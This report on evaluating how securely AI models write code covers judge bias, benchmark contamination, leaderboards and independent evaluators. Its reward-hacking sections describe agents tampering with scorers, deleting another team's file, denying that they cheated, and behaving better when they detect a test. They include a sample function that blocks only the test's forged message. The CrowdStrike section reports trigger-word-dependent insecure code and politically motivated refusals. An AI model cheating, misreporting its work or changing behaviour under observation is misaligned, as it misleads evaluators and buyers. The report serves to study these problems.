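The evidence on whether models favor their own code is older and weaker. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models judge whether functions were correct and compared their verdicts with test results. Only GPT-4-turbo was significantly more generous to its own code than to other models' code, and the effect size was negligible. However, the judges were often wrong. Even the best, GPT-4-turbo, had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21 with the tests on Java and 0.10 on Python. The models are also outdated and judged correctness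 rather than security, so the results don't rule out bias in current models that judge code security.

Code is easier to check independently than medical advice because it can be tested. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and trusted reference scores. An evaluator could use attack tests to supply the reference scores for code. Suppose 50% of each of two models' programs pass the tests, but the judge passes 65% of the programs from a model in its own family and 52% of the other model's. The judge has then favoured the model from its own family by 13 points. This method works only for weaknesses that tests can detect, but a judge that shows favouritism on those shouldn't be used to grade the weaknesses that tests can't detect.

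Evaluators can also copy a test from *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges for software engineering. The test leaves the code unchanged and adds a misleading cue, such as a statement that 80% of reviewers prefer one candidate. If the verdict changes, the judge was responding to something other than the code.

### Choosing and blinding the graders

The simplest protection is to use a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison. If that isn't possible, a panel with one judge from each family is better than a single judge, but the panel's composition still matters. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, switching away from a family-balanced panel changed the outcome of 18.5% of the comparisons between pairs of answers.

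Excluding each judge from grading its own family can create a new bias, because a different panel then grades each model. Suppose a comparison has four equally secure models and one judge from each model's family. Judge A passes 50% of programs, while the other three pass 70%. Model A scores 70% because judge A doesn't grade it, but each of the other models scores (50 + 70 + 70) / 3, or about 63%. The evaluator would have to correct for each judge's strictness, for instance by having all the judges grade the same set of programs from a model outside the comparison.

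When a judge compares two programs side by side, their order also affects its choice. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found the same weakness in judges of code. For the frontier models it tested, the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy after accounting for position was 8–24%. The evaluator should run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. If most pairs end in ties, the judge isn't suitable for the task.

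Length can also distort the result. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. A judge of code should therefore not see the model's explanation of why its program is secure. Removing comments also helps, and running every program through the same automatic formatter would remove some more of each model's style.

Hiding model names makes more sense with human reviewers, who may have a favourite vendor. It is just as important for each reviewer to grade the same number of programs from every model, in random order. If the two engineers who labelled the RiskyPy programs had each reviewed a different model, two equally secure models could have appeared 26 points apart.

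### Testing whether the ranking survives

The evaluator should write down the tasks, prompts, limits, oracles and reasons for excluding a model before seeing any scores. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth model family, Falcon, whose judge had returned a tie in 88.5% of its comparisons, against an average of 3.4% for the others. If they hadn't set their exclusion criteria before calculating any family bias, readers would wonder whether they removed Falcon because it spoiled the result.

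If the evaluator changes a template or corrects a faulty test during the run, they should rerun every model the change could affect. They should also read the same number of failed answers from each model. Someone who investigates only the surprising failures of a famous model will fix the test errors that lower that model's score and leave those that lower the others' scores.

The next step is to recalculate the ranking under other reasonable choices. The table shows invented func-sec@1 scores for three models:

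| Condition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 62% | 58% | 41% |
| Second shared prompt | 60% | 59% | 43% |
| Each model's best prompt | 63% | 66% | 44% |
| Temperature of 1 | 61% | 57% | 40% |
| Human review added | 55% | 54% | 38% |

Model C comes last in every row, so a buyer can safely drop it. Model A leads B in four of the five rows, but that count shouldn't decide between them, because the evaluator could have added more conditions that suit A. B leads when each model gets its best prompt, and that row matters most to a team that will tune its prompts. The shared-prompt rows are more relevant to a team that can't, and A's lead of one to four points there may be due to chance.

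Different oracles should have their own row because they can completely change the ranking, as they did for DeepSeek on the RiskyPy tasks. Averaging the scores of two oracles that disagree like this would hide the disagreement. The evaluator should have a person check an equal number of the disputed programs from each model to find out which oracle is right.

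## Can a model score well and still write insecure code in use?

A model that leads under every prompt, setting and oracle can still lose that lead when developers start using it. The test tasks may have been in its training data, or its vendor may have trained it heavily on the few weaknesses that the test covers. An agent may have cheated on the test. Developers' prompts may also contain something that the test prompts lacked, such as the name of the company.

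### Tasks the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data. It happens easily because most realistic tasks come from open-source projects that vendors also use to train their models. When a project fixes a vulnerability, the repaired code and its tests go online, often with a release note and a public discussion. A model trained later may reproduce the fix from memory but fail on an equally hard flaw in a company's private code.

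Contamination also makes a comparison unfair if some models have seen more of the test than others. Suppose two models can each solve half of the tasks they haven't seen. If model A has memorised the solutions to 20% of the test and model B has memorised none, A scores 60% and B scores 50%. Rydén and colleagues recognised that training data could bias a comparison, so they used a diverse set of datasets. Using varied datasets gives little protection when all of them are public.

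Outsiders can rarely search a vendor's training data, so they look for signs of memorization in the model's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such investigation. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from open-source Python projects. The company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and identified roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

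OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test how much GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about every task. GPT-5 was given the solutions and had 15 turns to draw out what each model remembered. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini, for example, recalled a fix to Django's username check, which had accepted names ending in a newline. A flaw like that could let a forged line into a log, so memorization is also a problem for security benchmarks built from public fixes.

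This method can prove that a model has seen a task but not that it hasn't, because a model may have learned from a solution without being able to recite it. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gave no estimate of how much this raised their scores.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same, because of contamination and faulty tests. Software engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious problems in 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it left out.

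The two problems make each other worse, because a model that has seen the original fix can pass a test with a hidden requirement while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it fails. The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

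OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so at least 10% of them must be broken tasks that it passed. Some of these had weak tests that accepted incomplete work. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

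### Disguising known tasks

An evaluator can keep a public task and change its appearance. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities*, creating VJBench-trans from 50 Java vulnerabilities, 35 from Vul4J and 15 from their own VJBench. The disguised repair tasks in LLMSecCode come from VJBench-trans.

The first kind of change replaces the names that a project's developers chose with synonyms. `checkDirectoryTraversal`, for instance, becomes `examineUnauthorizedPathAccess`. Names from Java's own libraries stay the same, since the code wouldn't run without them. The second kind changes the structure of the code without changing what it does:

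- reverse an if-condition and swap its two branches
- turn one kind of loop into another
- rewrite a compact conditional expression as an if-statement, or the reverse
- split a chain of function calls into separate steps, or join them
- move a function's argument into its own variable, or back
- reorder statements that don't affect each other

Wu and colleagues made three altered versions of each vulnerability, 150 in total: one with new names, one with a new structure and one with both. They ran the original tests to confirm that the flaw was still there and could still be fixed, and searched GitHub and Google to check that the altered code wasn't already public.

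Codex, an early OpenAI coding model that is now long outdated, did best, fixing an average of 10.2 of the 50 original vulnerabilities and 8.7 of the disguised ones. Memory could explain the difference, but the disguise could also have made the code harder to read, though some changes made a vulnerability easier to fix. An evaluator could separate the two effects by applying the same changes to vulnerabilities too new for the model to have seen. If the score falls just as much on those, memory isn't the cause.

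Newer models may have trained on the disguised code in VJBench-trans, which has been public since 2023. A capable model might also recognise the underlying problem because a synonym keeps the meaning of the name it replaces.

### Training for the test

A vendor can raise a model's benchmark score without training on the test tasks. Suppose it trains the model on thousands of new exercises about log injection, SQL injection and the other weaknesses that a well-known benchmark tests. The model's code becomes safer in those respects, but it may still leave out permission checks as often as before. In that case, the score overstates how secure the code is against weaknesses the benchmark doesn't test.

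Older repair research suggests how uneven a model's abilities can be. Wu and colleagues tested four models before and after other researchers had trained them on 143,666 fixes of general Java bugs. All four improved, and one went from repairing two vulnerabilities to repairing eight. Yet no model or repair tool in the study fixed the one case of a missing cryptographic step or either of the two cases of HTTP request smuggling, in which an attacker hides one web request inside another. With so few examples of each type, these failures may be due to chance.

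A patch could also pass the tests without removing the flaw. Codex produced patches that passed every test for an average of 15.5 vulnerabilities, but the researchers who read the patches found a correct fix for only 10.2. A model trained to pass such tests could learn to write more patches that pass but leave the flaw in place.

An evaluator can check for this kind of training by holding back some weakness types that popular benchmarks don't cover. A lower score on those types doesn't prove it, because they may be harder. But if model A beats model B by 15 points on the familiar types and only ties with it on the others, A's lead probably won't carry over to work that involves different weaknesses.

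### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose an agent asked to write the log function finds the security test, which tries to forge the entry "backup finished". It could write this:

```python
def record(log, time, msg):
    if "backup finished" in msg:
        return
    log.write(f"[{time}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

The function logs "hello" correctly and blocks the one forged message in the test. Any other forged message would get through.

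The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as forms of cheating. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

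| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. A low rate suggests that a model's scores on other tests are less likely to come from cheating. It doesn't show that the model writes safe code, because the scenarios don't measure secure coding.

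Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a set of British cybersecurity tests cheated, and most denied it when asked. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in agents' transcripts and treats the resulting rates as minimums, because the language model can miss cases.

An agent may also look up the solution during the test. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. In a task built from a public vulnerability, an agent with internet access could download the repaired version of the project. A developer might well want the agent to do that at work, but it couldn't do so for a flaw nobody has fixed yet.

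Instructions and shared files affect cheating too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Later, on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that hadn't. An evaluator should therefore start every run with a clean workspace and no memory of earlier runs. Otherwise, one model's score could depend on a cheat that happened to occur early.

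The evaluator should also prevent the agent from accessing the security tests and add attacks that don't appear in any file it can read. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. A run with cheating should count as a failure, because counting it as a success would favour whichever model cheats most. The report should list these runs separately.

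A model that detects a test may also produce more secure code than it would in ordinary use, which would raise its security score without breaking any of the test's rules.

### Words that have nothing to do with the task

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that is now outdated. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas such as databases and cryptography. For each task, it varied only one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a request. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added whom the code was for, with phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs".

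The experiment produced 30,250 answers per model, with 121 versions of each task and five answers to each version. When the prompt had no added words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed.

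CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Each version of the prompt had only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 programs. If the 19% also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Among 120 comparisons, we would expect three or four such gaps even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike doesn't publish its p-values or mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Several politically sensitive topics had the same effect, which is therefore better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

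A language model also graded the code. CrowdStrike checked its grades against one person's labels for 85 answers and found them 91% accurate. That may be accurate enough to detect a large effect, but this effect was eight points. If the code or its comments mentioned Tibet, the word may also have affected the grade. Attack tests on the same programs would have ruled that out.

CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code on purpose, and suggests that political training may have given these words negative associations that affected unrelated work. An ordinary benchmark would miss the effect because its prompts don't say who the customer is. A buyer can check for it by running the same tasks twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with the prompt its developers will use, including the company's name, country and industry.

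### Secret tasks and new tasks

Keeping the tasks secret, as Gray Swan does, is the most direct protection against contamination. OpenAI also favours privately written tasks. For public ones, it recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual text that helps developers find test material and remove it from their training data. Canary strings work only if every vendor filters for them, and a vendor that filters could score lower than one that doesn't.

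Keeping a test secret makes it harder to show that it is impartial. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the descriptions, tests and solutions. If a secret test rejects safe code written in one model's usual style, neither the vendor nor the buyer can discover the error. The evaluator should at least let independent reviewers inspect the tasks. A test of a hosted model also can't be kept fully secret, because every run sends the task descriptions to the vendor's servers.

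Tasks newer than a model's training data avoid the problem for a while and can be public. *Neural Transfer Learning for Repairing Security Vulnerabilities in C Code* (2021) argues for training a repair system on older vulnerabilities and testing it on the newest, because in practice the system will have to fix flaws that nobody has found yet. In a comparison, the tasks have to be newer than every model's training data. A fix published in June is new to a model whose training data ends in May but not to one whose data ends in August.

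That requirement can leave very few tasks. Wu and colleagues began with 933 vulnerabilities from 400 Java projects. Removing those without a suitable fix or test left 199, and they could reproduce only 42 that weren't already in Vul4J. Those 42 came from many years of records, so the last six months might supply only a few.

### Generated tasks

Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskyPy*, use language models to produce new tasks automatically. Their program starts with 12 risky areas of Python programming, such as running shell commands and checking logins, and forms 298 combinations of one, two or three areas. For each combination it does the following:

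1. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash writes a task that doesn't mention security, then checks that the task is realistic.
2. Ministral 3B, a small model, attempts the task. If DeepSeek judges that the code doesn't work, it simplifies the task.
3. GPT-4o-mini attempts the task. If neither Bandit nor Semgrep flags the code, DeepSeek rewrites the task to encourage riskier choices.

The program drops any task that still fails a check after three rewrites. After it removed near-duplicates, 101 prompts remained, at about five cents each. An evaluator could therefore afford a new set for every comparison, and no model would have been trained on it.

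But the selection can be unfair to the models used for it. In a hypothetical example, two models each write insecure code for 120 of 300 tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the 120 tasks the first model failed, that model will score zero if it repeats its answers. The second model will fail only about 48 of them, so it will seem much safer even though the two are equally secure. GPT-4o-mini would have this disadvantage on RiskyPy, and related models might share some of it. Ministral 3B would have an advantage on functional correctness, because the program kept only tasks it could solve.

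The chosen prompts were also easier for two models that had no role in building the set. Qwen3-4B wrote working code for 57.4% of the chosen prompts but only 20.4% of those rejected as too hard, while Seed-Coder-8B did so for 72.3% and 40.9%. Selection like this is unfair only to the extent that it changes the difficulty more for one model than for the others.

DeepSeek wrote the tasks on which Lunghi and colleagues' judge later rated it the most secure of three models. Nobody has measured whether DeepSeek benefited from tasks in its own wording. A buyer would be safer generating the tasks with models that aren't candidates.

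The analysers also limit what the tasks can cover. Four weaknesses account for 61% of the findings, and none of the findings is a missing permission check. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge this bias and plan to add other ways of judging security. SusVibes is built from human developers' mistakes, so its choice of flaws doesn't favour any model, but its tasks are public and models may learn them.

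### Auditing code in use

An audit of finished work uses the company's real prompts and projects instead of artificial tasks, and there is no fixed set of answers to memorise. Comparing models fairly is difficult, though, because developers may give their hardest jobs to the model they trust most. That model's code could then contain the most vulnerabilities even if the model is the safest.

Public complaints are even weaker evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, including 45 of agents tampering with tests and 15 of hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. A popular model will also get more complaints because more people use it, so the counts can't show which model misbehaves most often.

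A company can get a fairer comparison by randomly assigning its own coding jobs to two models for a few weeks. Security reviewers who don't know which model did which job would then examine an equal number from each. They should see the code as the model delivered it, before developers correct it. Abandoned jobs should count too, or a model could look safe because developers threw away its worst work. The company would still have to keep its usual safeguards during the trial, since some of the code will go into real products.

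## Who should run the evaluation, and how can outsiders check it?

Few companies can run a randomised trial for every model they consider, so most buyers rely on someone else's comparison. Nearly everyone able to run such a comparison has some stake in the result, which is a reason to check the work but doesn't show that it is wrong.

### What testers want and what they can see

Meta wrote CyberSecEval and used it to score its own Llama models. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a criticism of this practice across the industry by Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence. She warned that results can be biased when companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". However, Meta published unflattering scores, with its analyser flagging more than a third of the answers from two Code Llama models. These scores deserve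 more trust than flattering ones would, because they went against Meta's interest.

Model makers also know things that outsiders can only infer, such as what the training data contained and which version of a model answered a request. They can read a model's complete reasoning and afford far more runs than a university. OpenAI used those advantages when it ran o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and found the faulty tests described earlier.

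Companies that sell security tools gain if generated code looks dangerous. Endor Labs, CrowdStrike and Veracode have all published tests of generated code, and Veracode's competitor Checkmarx has funded one. This interest should affect the overall failure rate more than the models' ranking, because a scanner company has no obvious reason to prefer one model to another. The ranking can still change if the company grades the code with its own scanner. In their favour, these companies see vulnerabilities in their customers' code and can pay to test commercial agents.

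Academics usually have no product to sell and describe their methods in enough detail for others to find mistakes. Their main constraint is money, as the small budgets described earlier show. Some accept free credits from vendors, which can affect a comparison even if nobody asks for a favour. A model with donated credits might get 100 answers per task while its competitor gets ten. Researchers who need more credits next year may also hesitate to publish a result that is unfavourable to the vendor. Non-profits can face the same problem. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models, is funded by donations, but companies it has worked with have supplied access and tokens.

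Governments have no model to sell and can keep test material secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new programme that tests models on data they have not seen, though it starts with image interpretation rather than code. But a government may want its own country's companies to do well, and its testers often work closely with those companies. NIST, for example, based its draft guidance on evaluations partly on its experience working with leading American AI organisations.

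A buyer can look for comparisons from testers with different interests. If a scanner company, a university and a government institute use different tasks and all find model A safer than model B, their interests probably don't explain the result.

### When some vendors get more chances than others

An evaluator with no stake in the outcome can still bias a ranking through the access it gives vendors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks general-purpose models by having people vote for the better of two answers, each from an unnamed model. The site doesn't test the security of the models' code, but any leaderboard could have the same problem.

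A handful of companies could test several variants of a model privately before release and withdraw scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 4 points too high on average, while a competitor that submits one model gets no such advantage.

Some companies also received much more data from the site than others. The paper estimates that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. This data shows developers what users ask and which answers they prefer, so they can train models to suit those users. In the paper's experiments, even limited extra data improved performance on ArenaHard, a test set with the same kind of questions, by up to 112% relative to the original score. This result doesn't show how much Google or OpenAI gained.

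LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed the paper, replying that any developer could submit models for private testing and that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another submits more. This answers the charge of favouritism, but the best of 27 scores is still inflated even if every company could try 27 times. LMArena also objected that a language model grades ArenaHard, whereas people's votes determine the leaderboard. That objection is fair, and it means the 112% figure is limited evidence about the leaderboard.

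A secure-coding leaderboard could avoid this by publishing how many variants each vendor submitted and keeping every score. It should also test the released version on new tasks.

### What formal standards require

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires a laboratory to work impartially and not to let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its results. The laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, contracts and staff, and must show how it removes or reduces each one. It must also validate its methods and monitor the quality of its results, for instance by comparing them with other laboratories' results where possible.

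These rules allow some conflicts of interest if the laboratory controls them. An evaluator who applied them to secure coding might record that vendor B donated credits. The evaluator might then collect the same number of answers from every model and have the code reviewed by someone who doesn't know which vendor donated. But the standard covers many kinds of testing and doesn't specify which attacks to try on a log function. A laboratory could handle its conflicts well and still use an attack too weak to reveal the flaw.

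NIST AI 800-2 is closer to the subject. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces it as voluntary guidance for organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. It groups its practices under three headings:

1. defining the objectives and choosing benchmarks
2. implementing and running the evaluation
3. analysing and reporting the results

NIST published the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July, NAAIMES, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, still cited that draft in its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

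The NAAIMES guide says outside evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but may vary prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best. If they change the test along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guide also recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample, which would show whether most of the code a static analyser flags is safe.

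However, the guide leaves out agents, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. A buyer comparing coding agents needs all three. NIST's work on broader standards won't fill the gap soon. NIST has proposed an international standard on AI testing but expects the draft to be a general framework without specific methods. Another draft framework, NIST AI 200-2, was open for comment until 6 October 2026.

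None of these documents defines a test for the security of generated code. The nearest equivalent is probably ISO/IEC 5055, which measures software quality, including security, by counting weaknesses that automated analysis can detect in source code. It applies whether a person or a model wrote the code, but it has the problems of static analysis described earlier and doesn't check that the program does what it is supposed to do. A buyer can therefore learn something about how carefully the evaluator worked from a claim that a comparison "follows NIST guidance", but little about whether the attacks were any good.

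### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see only what a paying customer sees. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of them work inside the two companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

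Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which shows how much the right to redact matters. The report examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

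A committee of Britain's House of Commons then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to give even the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its terms in full in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's internal tests of whether models deceive, manipulate or cheat. They will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning.

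OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The public report will list what access Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

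Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

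In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale called the program's scope very narrow. Von Arx objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, who needed prior approval. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

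The evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. Anthropic's stated rule is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology. Goodfire has a different kind of tie. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down.

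The announced assessments mostly concern how models behave, how well safeguards work and how fast AI research is moving, so a buyer of coding tools can't use them to choose a model. But the same access could answer questions about secure coding. For example, an evaluator with access to the training data could search it for the tasks in SusVibes or CWEval. The result would be useful only if the evaluator were allowed to publish at least how many tasks it found and in which models' data.

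### Does open source make an evaluation impartial?

Rydén and colleagues argue that a large community of professionals must review any objective method of choosing a model, for instance through open-source development. They therefore made LLMSecCode's code and evaluation data public and used only datasets and tools that anyone can inspect, so this review doesn't depend on a vendor's permission.

Open source has already helped to correct an evaluation by an interested party. Hariharan and colleagues could count the CyberSecEval prompts that asked for insecure practices because Meta had published them. If Meta had released only the scores, outsiders could not have checked them.

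Another advantage of LLMSecCode is that anyone with suitable hardware can download its models and repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told an industry conference in October that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, EconoTimes reports.

But someone with the right skills still has to review the published code, and neither R3 nor R4, the requirements that Rydén and colleagues use to attest objectivity, covers whether anyone has. The people most willing to help may also have an interest in the result. A vendor's engineers will notice a bug that lowers their own model's score sooner than one that lowers a competitor's, so even honest corrections could gradually favour the vendors that take part.

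The code also can't show what an evaluator left out. Nobody could have learned from Chatbot Arena's software that Meta had tested 27 variants. And if the tasks are as public as the code, vendors can train on them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has proposed that evaluators state their aims and methods clearly but withhold sensitive material such as cybersecurity datasets, partly to prevent contamination. For secure coding, that would mean publishing the framework and a few sample tasks while keeping the scored tasks private.

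### What an evaluator should publish

| Item | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Code, in the exact version used | Whether templates, extraction and scoring work equally well for every model |
| All prompts and settings, including rejected ones | Whether one model got more tuning than the others |
| Raw outputs and agents' transcripts | Whether another oracle gives the same ranking, and whether answers were cut off |
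| Versions of models, harnesses and scanners | Whether the buyer can still get what the evaluator tested |
| Dates of the tasks and of every run | Whether the tasks are newer than each model's training data |
| Funding, donated credits and business ties | Who gains from the result, and whether a donor's model got more runs |
| Prior access | Which vendors saw the tasks or tested variants, and how many times |
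| Excluded models, tasks and runs, with reasons | Whether the ranking changes when they are put back |
| Limits on publication | Which conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see |

The raw outputs are probably the most useful item to publish, because a reader who distrusts the evaluator's scanner can run attack tests on the same programs without paying to generate them again. But the outputs also reveal a lot about the tasks, so an evaluator with 200 secret tasks could publish everything for 40 of them after each round and replace those 40 with new ones.

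The entries on funding and prior access are harder to check, because nobody can confirm from a report that a vendor gave no credits or never saw the tasks. A specific statement still helps, since a journalist, a former employee or the vendor's own records may later contradict it. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions, including any limits on publication, using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Other evaluators could do the same so that readers can compare the terms.

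If the tasks are secret, outsiders may suspect that the evaluator changed them after seeing the scores. A cryptographic hash can rule that out. Before the first run, the evaluator puts the tasks, tests and scoring rules into one file, computes its SHA-256 hash (a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file) and publishes the hash with the date. Later, an independent reviewer gets the file and recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed since that date. The hash doesn't prove that the tests are sound or that no vendor saw them in advance, so the reviewer also has to read the tasks and ask who else has had the file.

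## What do the 2026 comparisons show about current models?

Veracode (2026) reported in October that models passed an average of 62% of its security tests. A July study funded by Checkmarx found that 24–36% of the models' code was both secure and working. Also in July, Secure Code Warrior (2026), which trains developers in security, reported an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities per application that AI models built for it. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that all seven model families they followed had become safer. These groups gave the models different tasks and defined success differently, so a buyer can't compare their figures directly.

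### Are newer models safer?

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three successive releases of each model family. From each release, they tested the main model, which they call the flagship, and a smaller or cheaper "compact" model where the vendor offered one. The 32 models completed each of CWEval's 119 tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs.

No model family closed the functionality-security gap. At k = 1, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the change in each family's gap, in points, from its oldest to its newest flagship.

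| Family | Oldest and newest flagship | Change at k = 1 | Change at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | Not significant |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | Not significant |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not significant | −10.7 |

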